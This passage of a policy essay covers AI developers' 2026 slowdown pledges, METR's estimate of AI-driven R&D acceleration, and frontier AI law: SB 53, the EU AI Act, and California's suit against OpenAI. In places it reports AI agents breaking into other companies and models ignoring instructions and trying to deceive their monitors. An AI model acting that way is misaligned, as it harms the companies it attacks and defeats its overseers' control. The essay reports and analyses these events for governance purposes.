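The drops in perplexity look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the score falls. If he is right, perplexity could serve as an early warning, because developers could agree to stop at a certain score before anyone knows exactly what a model with a lower score can do.

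Pachocki also listed the weaknesses of a perplexity limit, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. More seriously, training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could stop at the agreed limit and keep making its model more capable by other means. Pachocki therefore wants other measurements alongside perplexity, which brings back some of the ambiguity that a single number was meant to remove.

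Altman and Brockman also argued for a broader principle of limiting how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

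Their plan relies on agreement between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the plan doesn't specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's scores come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Amodei, by contrast, wants a law under which a qualified agency would set the thresholds and regulators could block training, though he proposed no specific values either. He welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

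Publishing the figures may matter more than the proposed limits. In Gan's model, companies slow to a coordinated pace if they all reveal their capability findings at once. OpenAI has revealed one number, measured on its own data, and has accepted that rivals will learn from it. Neither Pachocki's proposal nor the initial press coverage mentioned any other developer agreeing to the limits.

### Twice the old speed

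While these appeals for restraint were circulating, between August and October, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. This project was separate from the embedded team's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

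On Anthropic's own index of test results, the increase was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls put their productivity at up to 12 times what it would have been without AI, but that METR considered this very weak evidence.

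The doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) puts the increase at between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on which tests are counted, and says it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a fair reason, and it illustrates how safety and transparency can conflict, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

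The finding suggests that the delay is small compared with the speedup. A developer moving at 1.9 times its old pace could stop for six weeks every year and still average about 1.7 times the old pace. METR's work ended in October, so it can't show whether the delay has slowed Anthropic.

Anthropic's hold on public releases does even less to limit the acceleration, because much of it comes from models the public has never seen. METR examined three such models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Of the measures Anthropic announced, only the 14-day wait and the postponed training directly address this use.

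The result may also have meant that Anthropic's remaining promise to wait applied, since a largely AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress is part of its policy's test for a "highly capable" model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the report and the policy that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

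Even if Cotra is right, the duty to delay might not apply, because it also depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. OpenAI has complained that it doesn't know its rivals' standards, which suggests that it would be hard to show that every competitor is careful. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not say that the policy required it.

### Who kept going

Google supported Amodei's appeal but kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Despite these warning signs and an incident of its own, Google released models more often than either company that paused.

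Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August, the same month it disclosed Muse's break-in. Musk backed Amodei but did not make a matching pledge at the time. xAI and Meta both later signed the White House accord on outside evaluation, which does not call for a slowdown. Among the leading Chinese developers, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, before Amodei's appeal, citing its own safeguards.

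The slowdown therefore came from two companies. They acted without waiting for the others, which they would not have done in a prisoner's dilemma if they cared only about competitive position. But the other companies did not treat their example as a norm to follow.

### Why the leaders slowed

One explanation is that the break-ins changed developers' incentives. A developer whose agents hack other companies faces angry victims, possible lawsuits and doubts about whether it controls its product. If so, companies should slow down soon after their own incidents and speed up again as attention fades. OpenAI's August pause fits this pattern well, but Google released more models after its agents broke into three companies. Anthropic denied that any incident caused its delay, though Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack as an example in his September appeal. The incidents help explain the timing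 of the autumn's restraint better than which companies took part.

Another explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed because their lead was large enough to let them. Alberto argues that these two dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions, while followers have no lead to give up. This explanation predicts that the two leaders would pause while Google continued, as happened, and that their restraint will weaken as Google catches up. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after Google claimed first place in coding, which counts slightly against the theory, but Anthropic had unreleased models and may still have believed it was ahead.

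Sceptics think the measures required little sacrifice or served the companies' interests. If so, firms would choose steps that outsiders can't see, keep selling their current products and ask for rules that burden others. Much of this matches Anthropic's conduct. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies. This partly answers Le Pogam's objection, but not for a company trying to reach the frontier.

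Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which gave the sceptics some support. An earlier essay, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, had imagined the company losing perhaps $2 billion of value a day if it had to pause both training and deployment. The rise in the share price is weak evidence either way, since Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, but it does suggest that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

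The companies also showed restraint when it required a larger sacrifice. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra when it had no share listing to promote. A company interested only in appearances could have chosen a smaller sacrifice than either of these.

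The clearest test will come in January. If Anthropic's safety work is unfinished and Google is ahead, a company that slowed because of its lead should start training anyway, and one that slowed for publicity would have little reason to keep waiting. If Anthropic extended the delay under those conditions and METR confirmed it, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the original six weeks.

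## Can law hold up norms that competition weakens?

No law would prevent Anthropic from extending its January delay or cutting it short. A developer that loses confidence in its rivals can drop a voluntary norm at any time. Law limits that choice by binding developers that would have dropped the norm as well as those that would have followed it. It can also let a court enforce a company's own promise.

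### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer always scores one point more by departing from the norm than by showing restraint. If developers that departed lost more than one point on average to a penalty, restraint would always score higher, and a developer would no longer need to trust its rival.

The average fine for a breach depends on how often regulators catch one. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests, and there is a one-in-four chance that a regulator will find out and win a fine. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter the company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which for OpenAI that year would be about $390 million.

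A company that breaks the law can face consequences besides fines, such as a court order to change its practices. Because their maximum fines are small, American laws depend heavily on these other consequences.

### What the law now requires

| Rule | Who it covers | From when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
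| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Anyone supplying a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) turns several of the voluntary norms into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can appear in a system card, but the card must be published by the time the model is released, whereas Grok 4's came six weeks late. A developer that materially changes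 its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the silent revisions that Zhu found would now be illegal if they were material.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes breaches more likely to be discovered.

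One clause of California's law addresses the marginal-risk argument. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it may disregard information only if people could easily get it from "a source other than a foundation model". It can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same one. Anthropic's first policy contained a similar rule, which the company was free to drop. California's version is narrower because it covers only the information in a model's answers and not, for example, a model's ability to carry out an attack.

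SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its framework is. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the law sets no threshold and does not require an audit. An earlier Californian bill included audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has since included audits in its frontier law, SB 315. New York's act is closer to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

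The EU's AI Act prescribes more of what a developer must do. Companies must evaluate and adversarially test models that pose systemic risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* summarises. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

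To help companies comply, the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

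Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which didn't sign, has to document its models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data, and it must test and secure any model with systemic risk. It loses only the code's ready-made way of proving compliance, though the Commission has warned non-signers to expect more requests for information.

### Four layers without a penalty

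The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: monitoring, internal checks, an outside auditor and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to AI Central, a newsletter hostile to the companies' safety campaign, the document has 308 words, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines or consequences for ignoring it.

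AI Central also claims that every signatory already had all four layers, which understates what the accord could add. In June, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no developer let an independent party review its safety evaluations, so the outside auditor would be new for most signatories if they took that layer seriously. But the signatories promised only what they "should" do, so it would be hard to accuse one of breaking its word. In terms of the earlier games, the accord may raise trust a little, but it doesn't change the payoffs.

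### Has the law changed what developers do?

Five developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. One of them, xAI, had previously published little and late, so reputation alone is less likely to explain its improvement. Yet the Institute's reviewers still found the frameworks weak on thresholds, outside audits, and who had the authority to act when a model crossed a threshold. California's law lets companies decide all three.

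Mistral signed the whole European code, including the safety chapter, but in June 2026 it still had not published a safety framework. This doesn't prove a breach, since the code lets companies give their full frameworks to the Commission and publish only summaries where necessary. The public may therefore learn less from a company signing the European code than from California's requirement to publish.

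Legal enforcement can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a conditional one. No one has shown that the law caused that change, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California. But any developer now has a good legal reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce.

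The year's AI break-ins showed another gap. SB 53, the main law on reporting AI incidents, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, the most widely covered AI incident of 2026. The attack apparently caused no deaths or injuries and no damage on that scale, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

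Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported to California, because the reports are confidential. The state will publish annual anonymised totals from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, and most of the evidence since then concerns what companies have written.

### California sues OpenAI

The most forceful state action so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids misleading business practices, and created a public nuisance.

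The first of these claims makes voluntary promises legally important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive because it was testing models that ignored instructions and tried to deceive their monitors. If he wins, a developer could be liable for a deceptive public promise even if no AI law required the promise. One disadvantage of relying on consumer law to enforce norms is that a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception.

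The fines would be trivial for OpenAI. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up any profits from unlawful practices, which could cost it far more.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It pointed to its detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its new safeguards. The objection is fair in one respect, because the figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own disclosures to the state. A company that searches its records and reports what it finds gives a prosecutor more evidence than one that never looks. But the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving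 blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

Other cases are less advanced. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their agents and disclose incidents. On 12 November, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

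On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. Bonta opened his formal investigation the same month. Legal pressure may have sped up the framework, but so may embarrassment over the attack.

### Developers that the thresholds miss

California's legislators meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. A threshold based on computing power can also miss an efficient company. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed the American AI industry, was based on V3, a model that DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and one-thirtieth of California's.

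Newer models probably take more computing power to train, and California's count includes later fine-tuning. But the revenue test exempts many of their developers from the heavier duties. A company that gives its weights away may earn well under $500 million and still give millions of people access to powerful abilities. Alibaba is different, because the law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

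Laws are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. California can win a judgment against a company with no office, bank account or paying customers in the state and then have no way to collect. European regulators have somewhat more power because they can restrict a model's supply in the EU, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The law therefore works best on the companies already most exposed to public pressure, and worst on some of the competitors that leading companies cite as a reason to loosen their promises.

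### The fight over state law

American companies and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a broad override of state laws, known as preemption, 99 to 1. Supporters then tried to add one to a defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

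In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The Justice Department created a task force the following month to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department was to withhold broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force can't displace a state law without winning in court. Congress, by contrast, can override state laws directly.

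The Justice Department has joined one of these disputes, xAI's April 2026 suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That law has little to do with frontier safety. In a separate case that is closer to the transparency norms, xAI argues that a California law requiring summaries of training data takes its trade secrets without compensation. The case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, warns that the result could affect transparency rules across the country.

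Federal preemption wouldn't necessarily weaken safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would face outside audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, enough to matter even to OpenAI. But the audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

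The two representatives put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the state laws described here gives a regulator that power. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, owed much of its influence to a regulator that could close a plant.

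*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. States could then still go further than Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but they are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end Senate debate and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature.

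### The California effect

State laws may still spread without help from Congress. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules in a rich market can raise standards elsewhere. California had tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and other states adopted similar limits. German carmakers that already met American standards then supported stricter rules in Europe, where some of their competitors would have to change more to comply. Vogel called this the California effect. Its opposite is the Delaware effect, in which governments attract business by loosening their rules.

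Vogel's account fits AI disclosure well. A company that publishes a safety framework for California has published it for everyone, and it needs to test a model for biological risks only once, however many countries it sells in. The politics fit too. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The June draft in Congress borrowed SB 53's $500 million threshold and used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

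The effect is weaker when a company can cheaply make a different version for each market, or can do without the strict market. Some developers have switched off features or delayed launches in Europe while going ahead elsewhere. A Chinese company that earns little in California could leave that market without losing much.

The spread of California's rules also depends on the federal government allowing them. The federal Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own rules for new cars, so California has needed federal waivers, and in 2025 Congress revoked several of them. If Congress similarly blocked California's AI rules, they would no longer apply in California and so would stop spreading elsewhere.

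### Whose rivals would the rules burden?

Critics of safety legislation suspect the motives of the companies that ask for it. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to use compliance costs to lock out competitors. Trump made a similar point when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

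A good economic argument supports the suspicion. Suppose the required tests and reports cost any developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.04% for one earning $13 billion. The accord adds to the concern by suggesting that its measures may later "make sense to codify" into law, in which case six companies would have drafted a rule that suited their own organisations.

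The timing of the companies' call for a slower pace is another reason for doubt, since it came just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called this "very suspicious timing" in Tom's Hardware, though she believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Some proposals would also burden open-weight developers most, whatever their sponsors intended. A bill before the House would require developers of advanced AI to keep a means of shutting their systems down, but developers can't shut down copies of a model that other people run on their own machines.

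The companies reply that the danger is real and that rules have to bind everyone, because otherwise developers will have to keep up with the least careful among them. They can also point to exemptions for smaller firms in SB 53 and in the law Amodei has proposed.

The history of SB 53 gives some support to those who doubt that AI safety laws are a form of regulatory capture. Anthropic backed the bill, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded opposition, or demands for amendments, from five business groups. OpenAI served subpoenas on some of the bill's supporters, one of whom accused it of intimidation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Companies that expected the law to shield them from competitors would hardly have fought it. But OpenAI has since dropped its opposition to Californian safety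 bills. By May 2026, large technology firms were lobbying for a single federal standard that would override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The companies seem to like some rules and dislike others, so the charge of capture has to be judged one rule at a time.

The objection that regulation favours large incumbents is weakest against a duty to publish test results, which costs little and exempts most small developers. It is stronger against licences, compulsory audits with few approved auditors, and any requirement that open-weight developers have no technical means of meeting.

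### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned in the same Tom's Hardware article against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The phrase is close to a legal description, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to hold back better products are among those courts distrust most. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would get those models later, and none of the three companies would have to fear losing customers to the other two.

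Courts might strike down such a pact even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe, but the court answered that antitrust law treats competition as beneficial and that only Congress can decide otherwise for a particular trade. A court would give the same answer to an AI company that argued competition itself makes its products dangerous.

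Courts have reason to be wary of safety agreements between competitors, because companies can also cooperate to avoid the cost of safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint pollution research programme to delay exhaust-cleaning devices, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A pact on AI safety could similarly become an agreement that no company will do more than the others.

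Many forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Rivals can generally share information about security flaws or develop common tests, and a company can delay a model by itself, as Anthropic has. The limits on capability that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed carry more risk because they would work only if competitors agreed to stop at the same point. Ferguson's agency enforces the antitrust laws, and he already regards the safety campaign as an attempt to exclude rivals.

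Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already offers a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government supervises. A law that set the same limit for everyone would also avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore ask Congress to make them both slow down, but they might break the law if they agreed between themselves to do so.
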